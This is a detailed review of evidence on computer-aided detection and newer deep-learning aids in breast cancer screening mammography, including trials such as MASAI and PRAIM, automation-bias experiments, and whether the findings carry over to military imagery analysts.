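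Over several rounds, the number of cancers found becomes a less useful measure, since a clinic that finds cancers earlier has fewer left to find. A successful aid should then reduce interval cancers and help readers find cancers at smaller sizes and earlier stages, which Levman also accepts as a fair test. Interval cancers were no rarer with CAD in Lehman's data. Stage and size did not improve in the 2011 study, although stage did in the Medicare records. The objection therefore weakens the evidence against CAD but does not show that CAD helps. Levman concludes that it does help, because the two studies that found the least benefit are also the most exposed to this problem. But even if those studies are biased, the true benefit could just as well be close to zero.

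### Decisions before and after the prompts

The most favourable results came from studies in which a radiologist recorded a decision on each mammogram before and after seeing the software's prompts. Each woman served as her own comparison, so differences between clinics or patients could not affect the result.

The best-known study of this type is by Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey, who screened 12,860 women in Texas over a year. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that they found almost 20% more cancers with CAD. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* gives the counts as 41 cancers without CAD's prompts and 49 with them, a difference of eight. The share of women recalled rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, or about 154 more women. Roughly one in nineteen of these additional recalls led to a cancer, about the same rate as for the radiologists' unaided recalls. CAD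 would have been a reasonable purchase if clinics everywhere had matched this performance.

*Meta-Analysis of Computer-aided Detection in Screening Mammography and Independent Double Reading* (Chang, Nishikawa and Pesce, 2008) pooled seven such studies with 55,937 women. CAD raised the odds of finding a cancer by 10% and the odds of recall by 13%. Nishikawa held shares in and received royalties from Hologic, an imaging company, so the choice of studies deserves a close look. The result is still far more modest than Freer and Ulissey's.

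Under the FDA's procedure, the second decision can only add cancers and recalls, so this design cannot show that CAD reduces either. Any cancer found at the second look counts in CAD's favour, even if a second look without prompts would have found it. If radiologists search less carefully at first because they know that prompts will follow, the cancers they overlook lower the "unaided" result. A miss caused by CAD then either drops out of the comparison or, if a prompt leads the radiologist to the cancer, counts as a benefit. The eye-tracking evidence of shorter first searches supports this concern.

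Records from whole clinics do capture such misses, because they allow a comparison between readers who expect prompts and readers who do not. But they also mix the effect of CAD with everything else that differs between clinics or years, so neither design can replace the other.

Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*, pooled ten studies of CAD in routine screening. They found no significant effect on the odds of finding a cancer (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.96 to 1.13), while the odds of recall rose by between 9% and 12%. Their result is compatible with Chang's because both confidence intervals include gains of 6% to 13% in the odds of finding a cancer, though Taylor and Potts's also includes no gain.

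*A systematic review of computer-assisted diagnosis in diagnostic cancer imaging*, published later, also covered other cancers. It found no evidence that aids that mark possible cancers improved radiologists' accuracy overall. Aids that help classify a known finding did somewhat better for breast cancer.

### One reader with CAD against two readers

British screening programmes already used two readers, so the practical question was whether CAD could replace one of them. Fiona Gilbert led a randomised trial of this at three English centres. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that the researchers assigned 31,057 women to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28.

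The main comparison comes from the largest group, 28,204 women whose mammograms were read both by two readers and by one reader with CAD. The two readers found 199 cancers and the single reader with CAD found 198, which is good evidence that the two procedures find about the same number. The single reader with CAD recalled 3.9% of the women and the two readers recalled 3.4%, a significant difference of about 140 women. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review that examined 53 articles in full, rated only this study on the question good enough to include in its graded evidence.

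In the trial, sensitivity was 87.7% for two readers and 87.2% for one reader with CAD. According to the review, both procedures found 170 of the cancers. Only the two readers found another 29, and only the reader with CAD found another 28. The trial used the sum, 227, as its total number of cancers. That total excludes cancers that both procedures missed, so the true sensitivity of each was lower and the percentages are not comparable with Lehman's. The two procedures can still be compared fairly with each other because the same women went through both.

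The trial did not test a single reader without CAD, so it supports the software only if one unaided reader would have found fewer cancers than two. There is good evidence that this is generally true. Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology* reports that adding a second reader finds 4% to 13% more cancers. If the trial's single readers were ordinary readers, CAD helped them by an amount in that range, which is also about what Chang and colleagues found. But if those readers were more able, or more careful because they worked alone in a trial, the software may have contributed less. The 28 cancers that only the reader with CAD found do not settle this, because the readings differed in who read the mammograms as well as in the use of CAD.

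Single reading is the norm in American clinics, and Yee (2008) quotes Gilbert's team as saying that CAD could raise detection in such settings to the level of two readers. American records from the following years do not show such an improvement. The English readers had a recall rate less than half the American one and worked in a trial that measured their performance, so the same software may have had more to add there, or the readers may have given it more attention.

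Taylor and Potts still preferred a second human reader. When a further judgement settled disagreements between two readers, a process called arbitration, programmes raised the odds of detecting cancer by 2% to 15% and reduced the odds of recall by 4% to 8%. CAD has no equivalent to arbitration. A prompt can make a reader reconsider, but it gives no reasons for suspecting cancer and cannot provide reasons for judging a result normal.

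### The Charlotte practice

Matthew Gromet's study of a large practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, appears to show a much bigger benefit. Until 2003, two of the practice's nine radiologists read each screening mammogram. After that, one radiologist read each mammogram with CAD. Gromet reviewed 112,413 screens read by two radiologists and 118,808 read by one with CAD.

Diagnostic Imaging reports that in double reading, the first reader had a sensitivity of 81.4% and recalled 10.2% of women, and the second reader raised these figures to 88% and 11.9%. Levman's review puts the sensitivity of a single reader with CAD at about 90%, nine points higher than the first reader's. According to Health Imaging's *Study shows breast CAD enhances single-reader performance*, Gromet concluded that CAD was an effective alternative to double reading, with similar and perhaps greater benefits.

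Much of the nine-point gain probably comes from differences in how each group's misses were discovered. The first reader found 4.12 cancers per thousand women, which at a sensitivity of 81.4% implies 5.06 in all. The second reader found about 0.33 more, and about 0.61 were discovered after both readers had cleared the images. The 0.33 count as misses for the first reader only because a second reader looked at the same images. The later readers with CAD worked without a second reader, so some of their misses would have gone undetected until the next screening round.

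If none of the second reader's cancers would have surfaced within the year, the first reader's sensitivity under the rules that applied to the CAD group would have been

4.12 / (4.12 + 0.61) = 87%.

The advantage of CAD then shrinks from nine points to about three. Here, Levman's problem of hidden cancers favours the software instead of counting against it. A gain of three points would still be worth having, but the two groups come from different years at one practice, and the radiologists might have improved by that much without CAD as they gained several years of experience.

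The table sets the main comparisons side by side.

| Study | Comparison | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Same screens, before and after prompts | Odds up 10% | Odds up 13% |
| Fenton's 2007 study | Same clinics, before and after purchase | 4.15 to 4.20 per thousand | 10.1% to 13.2% |
| Fenton and colleagues (2011) | Same clinics, before and after purchase | No significant change | 8.4% to 8.9% |
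| Lehman and colleagues | Different screens, without and with CAD | 4.1 per thousand in both | 9.1% and 8.7% |
| Gilbert's trial | Same women, two readers and one with CAD | 199 and 198 | 3.4% and 3.9% |

A gain of a few percent in the cancers found would fit every row. No gain would also fit, if the improvement in the first row comes from that study's design and the English readers were good enough without help. The records from ordinary clinics don't fit the large gain expected from the early tests.

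### The arithmetic of false prompts

The software can mark most missed cancers, but it helps little because those marks are so rare among the false ones. Even on the optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues considered, a reader going through a thousand screens has to recognise one mark on an otherwise missed cancer among 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

That one mark is on a place that the reader has already passed over or thought harmless. A reader who looks again at such a place and still sees nothing alarming will nearly always turn out to be right. At three seconds per mark, checking them all would take 100 to 200 minutes for each additional cancer. In the British trial, by contrast, a reader came across a correctly prompted cancer every few cases, so had far more reason to take each prompt seriously.

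Small changes in how often readers accept false marks also have a large effect on how many healthy women are recalled. In Fenton's 2007 study, CAD led to about 31 more recalls per thousand women, and in the 2011 study it led to five more. If each additional recall resulted from one false mark, readers accepted only about 1% of the false marks in the first study and about 0.2% in the second. Such small differences may be why Taylor and Potts found that CAD's effect on recall varied so much from study to study.

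Fenton's team estimated in 2007 that clinics would recall 157 women and perform 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found with CAD. Freer and Ulissey's study, which used the same decision rule under more attentive conditions, had 19 recalls per additional cancer. The estimate of 157 is uncertain because it assumes that CAD increased the number of cancers found. Based on the raw change in the detection rate, from 4.15 to 4.20 per thousand, the figure would be about 600.

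### The cost and the separate payment

The United States spent more than $400 million a year on CAD, according to figures from Lehman and colleagues. About 80% of the country's 38.8 million annual mammograms were for screening, and radiologists read 83% of those, or about 26 million, with CAD. Medicare paid roughly $7 for the use of CAD on each screen, and many private insurers paid more than $20. With total spending of $400 million, the average was around $15. Even if CAD found one additional cancer per thousand women, the software fees would come to about $15,000 per additional cancer, before the cost of examining healthy women recalled because of CAD.

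In November 2007 the American insurer UnitedHealthcare considered cutting payment for CAD but postponed a decision, according to headlines listed with Yee's article. Medicare also had reason to reconsider what it paid. Neff (2011), in *CAD Ineffective, Counterproductive For Breast Cancer Patients*, puts the 2009 payment at about $12 per screen, which added 9% to 15% to the price of the mammogram.

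In an editorial accompanying Lehman's 2015 study, Fenton argued that Medicare should stop covering the software, according to Imaging Technology News (2015). Lehman told HealthDay that a clinic might still want CAD if it saved radiologists time, which her study had not measured, but that this was an administrative matter and patients should not bear the cost.

The separate payment for CAD ended soon afterwards. American doctors bill insurers with codes that the American Medical Association maintains. The association's panel recommended deleting the two codes for CAD and introducing new mammography codes that cover the examination "including CAD when performed", according to AuntMinnie's *How to prepare for radiology coding changes in 2017*. EmblemHealth (2016), a New York insurer, told doctors that the change would take effect on 1 January 2017. Medicare's claims system could not yet process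 the new codes, so Medicare kept its older mammography codes for another year and changed their descriptions, according to ICD10monitor (2017).

Medicare had stopped paying for each use of the software without ever deciding whether it worked, so a clinic could no longer earn more by switching it on. Combining two services in one code often lowers the total payment, but AuntMinnie reported that Medicare's proposal for 2017 avoided the usual cut in what it paid physicians for their work. Nearly all clinics owned CAD by then, and they had no financial reason to stop using it.

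## What newer AI systems changed

Newer aids have a better record than the older software they replaced. In a Swedish randomised trial, radiologists working with a newer aid found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without one, and they did a little over half as many readings. But the newer aids still make mistakes, and experiments since 2023 suggest that those mistakes can mislead even very experienced radiologists.

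### A score for the whole examination

CAD's designers largely decided in advance which features the program should look for, such as clusters of bright specks. Newer aids use deep learning, in which a program learns from many examples which patterns go with cancer. The Swedish trial used Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that Transpara's developers used more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. These included earlier mammograms with visible cancers that radiologists had missed. CAD tended to miss the same cancers as the radiologists using it, so training on such cases could make an aid more useful than its overall accuracy suggests.

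Transpara gives each examination a score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations fall at each level. It can also place prompts on suspicious areas, each scored from 1 to 98. To avoid distracting the readers, the Swedish researchers allowed prompts only on examinations that scored 8 or more. Of the first 39,996 women whose images the system analysed, 23% had such a score, so at least 77% of the examinations had no prompts. In the British trial, CAD had placed prompts on about 82% of the normal cases.

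A score for the whole examination also makes triage possible. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis from January 2026, distinguishes three uses for newer aids: independent second reading, triage, and showing prompts to radiologists as they read. Clinics had used CAD to show prompts, and the Swedish trial combined prompts with triage.

### The MASAI trial

Kristina Lång, a radiologist at Lund University, led the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to screening with AI or to ordinary double reading. The same 16 radiologists read the images of both groups. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

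In the AI group, one radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The second could see the first's assessment, as is usual in that region. The system flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists knew the score from the start but turned on the prompts only after reading the images without them.

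Lång and colleagues chose to show the score first because, they wrote, they wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They hoped that radiologists would dismiss more harmless signs on low-scoring examinations and look harder at high-scoring ones. The City University researchers had studied how a very similar bias caused missed cancers.

The scores separated the women sharply. Lång and colleagues give the figures for the women in the interim analysis:

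| Score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Cancers per thousand women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The results for the whole trial are in two later papers, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the interval cancer counts.

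| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per thousand) | 262 (5.0 per thousand) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per thousand) | 93 (1.76 per thousand) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
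| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Sensitivity was lower in both groups than in the American studies, partly because the Swedish researchers followed women for two years, which gave more missed cancers time to appear.

These rates correspond to a *d′* of about 2.8 without AI and 3.0 with it. Radiologists with AI were therefore better at telling cancer from normal tissue than pairs of unaided radiologists. Fenton's 2007 study found no such improvement with CAD.

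The additional cancers also look more important than the extra ones found with CAD, which were mainly DCIS. Of the 76 additional cancers in MASAI, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread beyond their original site. There was no increase in low-grade DCIS, the type most likely to remain harmless.

### Interval cancers and early detection

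Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome, because finding more cancers at screening helps women only if it prevents some from growing or spreading. The trial tested non-inferiority, meaning that AI would pass if the researchers could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI passed by a narrow margin.

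The 12% reduction in interval cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), although the Lancet's press text, which ecancer reproduces, presents it as established. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per thousand women with AI, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

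The higher sensitivity therefore comes almost entirely from finding more cancers at screening. By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, and a gap of 65 is larger than chance would usually produce.

If the control group had 65 similar undiagnosed cancers, its true sensitivity was 262/420, or 62%, and AI's advantage was much larger than reported. If the 65 additional cancers in the AI group would never have harmed anyone, removing them lowers that group's sensitivity to 273/355, or 77%, and AI's advantage to about three percentage points. The next screening round should help distinguish these possibilities, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group.

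### What MASAI could not test

MASAI tested triage, visible scores and prompts together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. It also had no group in which a single radiologist read examinations without AI. The software appears to have more than made up for the loss of the second reader on most examinations, but two radiologists still read the examinations that contained most of the cancers.

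The workload saving also depends on the comparison with double reading, because nearly all of it came from dropping the second reader for more than nine examinations in ten. In American clinics, where only one person reads each examination, the same procedure would increase the number of readings by about 7%.

The results do not show whether low scores made radiologists miss cancers they would otherwise have found. Radiologists had good reason to trust a low score. In the interim data, only 2.5% of the cancers found at screening had scores of 1 to 7, compared with about 77% of the women without such a cancer. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.03, which is too favorable to the software because it leaves out missed cancers. Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which 45% of interval cancers had scored 10. If the other 55% all scored 1 to 7, including interval cancers would raise the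 ratio to about 0.17, half the 0.35 estimated earlier for a missing CAD prompt. A rational radiologist would therefore find a low score more reassuring than a missing CAD prompt, and would be more likely to dismiss a doubtful sign of cancer when the software had scored it too low.

A rough check gives no sign of a large loss. In the same earlier research, 10% to 13% of cancers found at screening scored below 10. If that held in the interim control group, its pairs of readers would have found 20 to 26 such cancers. Single readers in the AI group found 36. However, the earlier research covered other populations, and the single readers had prompts for examinations that scored 8 or 9.

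A better test is under way. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that Lång's team is running the same software on the control group's images. (The headline is wrong, as the AI group had slightly fewer interval cancers.) The results will show how often radiologists who never saw the scores found cancers that the software would have scored low, similar to the baseline from the City group's second experiment. The comparison will still be imperfect, because low-scoring examinations had two readers in the control group and usually one in the AI group.

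All the readings took place at one Swedish centre with one make of mammography machine and one version of the software. The radiologists, most of them experienced, recalled about 2% of women, compared with about 9% in Lehman's American data. A clinic with less experienced readers or a higher recall rate might get a different result.

### PRAIM and the alert after a normal reading

A much larger German study, PRAIM, used an aid that interrupts readers only when they disagree with it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the screens of 461,818 women at 12 sites. At least one of the two readers used the aid for 260,739 of the women.

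The aid, made by the German company Vara, tags more than half of all examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also selects about 1.5% as highly suspicious but does not reveal this at first. If the radiologist calls one of these examinations normal, an alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist must accept or reject the alert.

Radiologists received 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, whereas CAD produced thousands of false marks for each additional cancer, so an alert gives a radiologist far more reason to look again than a CAD mark did. The alerts also don't flag cancers that the radiologist has already reported.

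Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second reader might have caught some of them. The outcome of the 1,156 rejected alerts is unknown, and some may have been correct warnings about cancers that appeared later.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval, 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women with AI, but the difference was not significant. More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per thousand. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, was not significant. This pattern resembles the results for CAD more than those of MASAI. There were no data on interval cancers to show whether the earlier diagnoses helped.

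PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the aid. Some used Vara's software to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to another program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. Without adjustment, the detection rate was only slightly higher with the aid, at 6.4 per thousand against 6.0. The researchers corrected for the readers and the tags, and their checks support the correction, but the size of the benefit depends on it. Two of the researchers, Stefan Bunk and Christian Leibig, worked for Vara.

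The "normal" tag could cause omission errors, since radiologists see it before they examine the images. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Tagged examinations may be easier, so the shorter time does not prove that radiologists searched less carefully.

The counts give a rough idea of how many cancers the "normal" tags may have led radiologists to miss. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software classed as normal. At the same rate, they would have found 36 among the 154,891 such examinations in the AI group, but they found 20. The shortfall of 16 is borderline statistically significant. It may also reflect the way radiologists switched programs, and some in the control group had probably seen the tags in the worklist. The tags did not make radiologists less willing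 to recall women overall. They recalled 1.2% of the women with tagged examinations in the AI group, against 1.1% in the control group. The alerts led to 204 diagnoses, far more than the 16 cancers that the tags may have caused radiologists to miss.

### Other trials of newer aids

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, discusses MASAI alongside two other prospective trials. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which the same images went through several reading procedures, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval, 0% to 9%). The software alone found about as many as the two radiologists. The radiologists did not see its results while reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 paper, so the trial measures the software's performance but not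 its effect on a reader's judgement.

AI-STREAM, in South Korea, is closer to the American use of CAD, because one radiologist read each mammogram. Detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per thousand women with AI, without a significant change in recalls. The review classes it as a paired comparison. If the same radiologist decided before and after seeing the prompts, the result has the same weakness as Freer and Ulissey's favourable study of CAD, because it cannot show whether the first look was careless. The review also pools the three trials but advises against using the combined figure, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

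*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Denmark's national programme found 7.0 cancers per thousand screens before it introduced AI and 8.2 afterwards, while the share of healthy women recalled fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Other changes in the programme could have contributed, but in comparable records CAD had never increased cancer detection and reduced false alarms at the same time.

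A score can also guide the choice of a further test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial in women with negative mammograms but high AI risk scores. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. All the women in that comparison had high scores, so it measures the value of the scan and provides little evidence about how a score affects someone reading a mammogram.

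Britain is testing whether one specialist with AI can replace two. In November 2026 the NHS began inviting women to join a trial that will include nearly 700,000 of them at 30 sites over three years, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The trial's results could show whether Sweden's success extends beyond one group of radiologists.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

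The trials measure the combined effect of an aid's correct and incorrect outputs. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues studied what happens when the aid is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks and what should happen next. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves.

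The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct category.

| Radiologists | Average experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

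Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the two more experienced groups to follow a suggested category that was too high, so the experiment produced commission errors as well as false reassurance.

These falls do not measure how much harm the wrong suggestions caused. The experiment compared mammograms that came with correct suggestions to 12 that came with wrong ones. Those 12 may have been harder to read, and there were no unaided readings of them for comparison. A wrong category also does not necessarily mean a missed cancer, since it may be only one step away from the right one.

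Unlike CAD, the staged system gave a conclusion about the whole mammogram. Screenshots in AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) show that it could also mark suspicious areas with a heat map, a coloured overlay. Radiologists may find it harder to disregard a stated conclusion than a mark that only prompts them to look again. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the researchers chose the error rate of 12 in 40, so the results do not indicate how often a real product would mislead anyone.

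MASAI's radiologists, by contrast, often overruled the software when it flagged an examination as extra high risk. They had instructions to recall nearly all these women but recalled only 38.9% of them, according to Hernström and colleagues. Their programme recalls few women, and they could take doubtful cases to a meeting with a colleague. They had also seen many false flags, whereas Dratsch's radiologists started with ten correct suggestions in a row. However, radiologists who readily reject false alarms can still be falsely reassured by a low score.

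### Later experiments on wrong advice

Most later experiments have changed the task instead of repeating Dratsch's, but several support the general finding. The eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, described earlier, comes closest to the City group's question. Radiologists in that experiment did much worse with a newer aid on the cancers it had missed.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on 20 scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without it and 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Unlike Dratsch's experiment, this one has an unaided baseline, but each percentage rests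 on only 30 readings and concerns false prompts rather than missing ones.

The harm can also appear after the reader has interpreted the image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation that gave trainee radiologists wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. The trainees' decisions about what to do next got significantly worse, but their choice of BI-RADS category did not. In 19.4% of the cases where they had chosen the correct category, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. An experiment that recorded only how they read the image would have missed most of this harm.

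Trainees follow an aid for different reasons. In another 2026 study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some changed a rating because the AI had marked something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. An aid is meant to help readers catch what they overlooked, but counting how often they switch to its answer does not distinguish those corrections from automation bias.

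### How often an aid errs and what each error costs

The favourable trials and the worrying experiments do not contradict each other, because they measure different quantities. Suppose an aid is wrong in a share *e* of cases. When it is right, readers' accuracy rises by an average of *G* percentage points, and when it is wrong, their accuracy falls by *L*. The overall effect is

change in accuracy = (1 − *e*) × *G* − *e* × *L*.

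Trials such as MASAI measure an aid's overall effect. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice try to measure *L*, the harm done by each error. A better aid lowers *e*, the error rate, so it can produce a large overall benefit even if *L* stays the same.

In a 2025 experiment with X-ray images, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right (*G*) and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (*L*). For students, the figures were 13.0 and 9.6. At those rates, even students would gain overall unless the AI was wrong in more than about 58% of cases.

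An overall gain can hide a loss on the cases that matter most. The students gained 4.4 points across all the images but lost 3.4 points on those that showed disease. In screening, more than 99% of women have no cancer, so better decisions about healthy women could easily hide a fall in sensitivity, and the calculation has to cover cancers alone. The next table combines the 32-point loss that Taib and colleagues measured on cancers the aid had missed with an assumed gain of five points on the other cancers.

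| Share of cancers the aid misses | Change in readers' sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 25% | −4.3 points |
| 10% | +1.3 points |
| 5% | +3.2 points |

The exact figures mean little, since the loss is estimated from only 14 cancers and the gain is invented. But they show how a lower error rate can turn a harmful aid into a useful one, even if readers get no better at noticing its mistakes. The aid misses fewer cancers in the last row than in the first, but each woman whose cancer it misses is just as badly off.

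Those women may also have particular kinds of cancer. In MASAI, radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI than without it (31 against 40), while detections of most other types rose. Lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could be chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a retrospective study that found no sign of lower AI scores for this type. If the difference is real, a woman with a lobular cancer would have been better off with two unaided readers, even though the trial's average result favoured AI.

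*L* may also change as aids improve and readers come to trust them more. Halving the error rate would not reduce harm if each error then did twice as much damage. In MASAI, the advantage in cancers found grew from 20% at the interim analysis to 29% at the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the aid and come to trust it, although chance could also explain the change. Lång and colleagues warned that this trust could become over-reliance in time.

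An aid's error rate can also rise again after readers have learned to rely on it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites. The system had been more sensitive than the first human reader on stored images, but the new images were different enough that the researchers had to reset its thresholds. They could do so safely because the system was not yet influencing decisions. In the example above, if an aid that missed 5% of cancers began to miss 20%, it would go from raising its readers' sensitivity by about three points to lowering it by more than two. A clinic that relied on interval cancers to detect the change might not notice it for two years.

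## Which findings carry over to imagery analysis

Radiologists working with the newest mammography aids still do much worse on cancers that the aid has missed. Extending that finding to imagery analysts takes an argument with four premises:

- Readers miss more cancers when the aid has missed them.
- Analysts do a similar task, searching cluttered images for rare and ambiguous signs with prompts on the screen.
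- The software tends to fail on targets that analysts also find hard.
- Analysts cannot easily learn when the software has failed.

The conclusion is that analysts using the software will miss more of the targets it does not mark than they would have missed without it. Evidence that they miss more unmarked targets than marked ones would not be enough to show this, because the unmarked targets may be harder to find.

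*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), by US Army researchers, draws on medical CAD research when it discusses displays that mark possible threats for soldiers. Several older military experiments test parts of the argument directly.

### A search for missile launchers in radar images

The closest test is nearly thirty years old. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997), 12 volunteers from an American air base searched radar images for a Scud missile launcher. None had used radar sensors in operations, though nine had taken part in earlier experiments with such images. The images came from test flights over Florida, where the Air Force had parked a real launcher near a similar-looking truck and a communications van.

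A program put four boxes on each image, on the spots it rated most likely to be targets. In a third of the images, all four boxes were on background. Each volunteer went through 180 images with the boxes and the same 180 without them, and clicked on the place where the launcher seemed to be. The volunteers found it 79% of the time with or without the boxes. As in the British trial of CAD, the average hid large differences between images:

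| Launcher found | Open ground | Beside a line of trees | Among scattered trees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes (all images) | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| Boxes on background only | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Boxes on launcher and truck | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| Boxes on all three vehicles | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

When the boxes missed every vehicle, the volunteers did eight points worse than their unaided average, a statistically significant difference. Every image contained a launcher and the volunteers had to click somewhere, so reluctance to report cannot explain the drop. In the City University experiments, by contrast, a stricter threshold for reporting may explain much of the gap.

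The unaided average covers all 180 images, while each of the other rows covers a different 60, which weakens the comparison. On open ground, the volunteers did best when every box was wrong. Wrong boxes are unlikely to have helped them, so the groups of images probably differed in difficulty. The true effect of the misplaced boxes could therefore be larger or smaller than eight points. The volunteers' unaided results on the same 60 images would show which, but See and colleagues compared the misplaced-box results only with the unaided average for the full set. They had not planned this part of the analysis.

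In the readings with the aid, every image had four boxes, so the experiment tests misplaced prompts, like those on 11 of the cancers in the City group's set. It provides no evidence about images on which the software marks nothing.

Most of the earlier experiments that See and colleagues review found that prompts helped people find or identify military targets. In several of them, though, missing prompts could do little or no harm. Fulkerson (1980), for example, always put a box on the real target and varied only the number of false boxes. With one false box per image, people were faster and more accurate than with no aid, but eight false boxes removed the benefit. In a 1986 simulation by Jauer and colleagues, people found 67% of targets without an aid, 90% with an aid that made one false mark per image, and 67% with an aid that made three.

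### Unmarked targets beside marked ones

A satellite image of a military base may show dozens of vehicles, so an analyst can be looking at a correct prompt when the software has missed another target nearby. Mammography offers little evidence about this situation, because most women with breast cancer have a single tumour.

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) had eight Army personnel and eight civilians search for tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain shown on the walls of a room. A simulated helmet display pointed to every tank and half the mines, but never to the soldiers. On one trial in ten, a nuclear device also appeared near a tank or a soldier. The display never pointed to the device, although participants were told to report it before anything else and it stood out more from the background than the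 other targets did.

Participants found the device in 72% of trials when it was near an unmarked soldier and in 53% when it was near a marked tank (p = 0.002). Some of this gap may come from the procedure, because each trial ended once the participant reported a target. Participants found marked tanks much sooner than unmarked soldiers, so they had less time to come across the device. An analyst who confirms a box and moves on to the next image would run the same risk of missing something else, though the risk would be lower if the analyst had to account for the whole scene.

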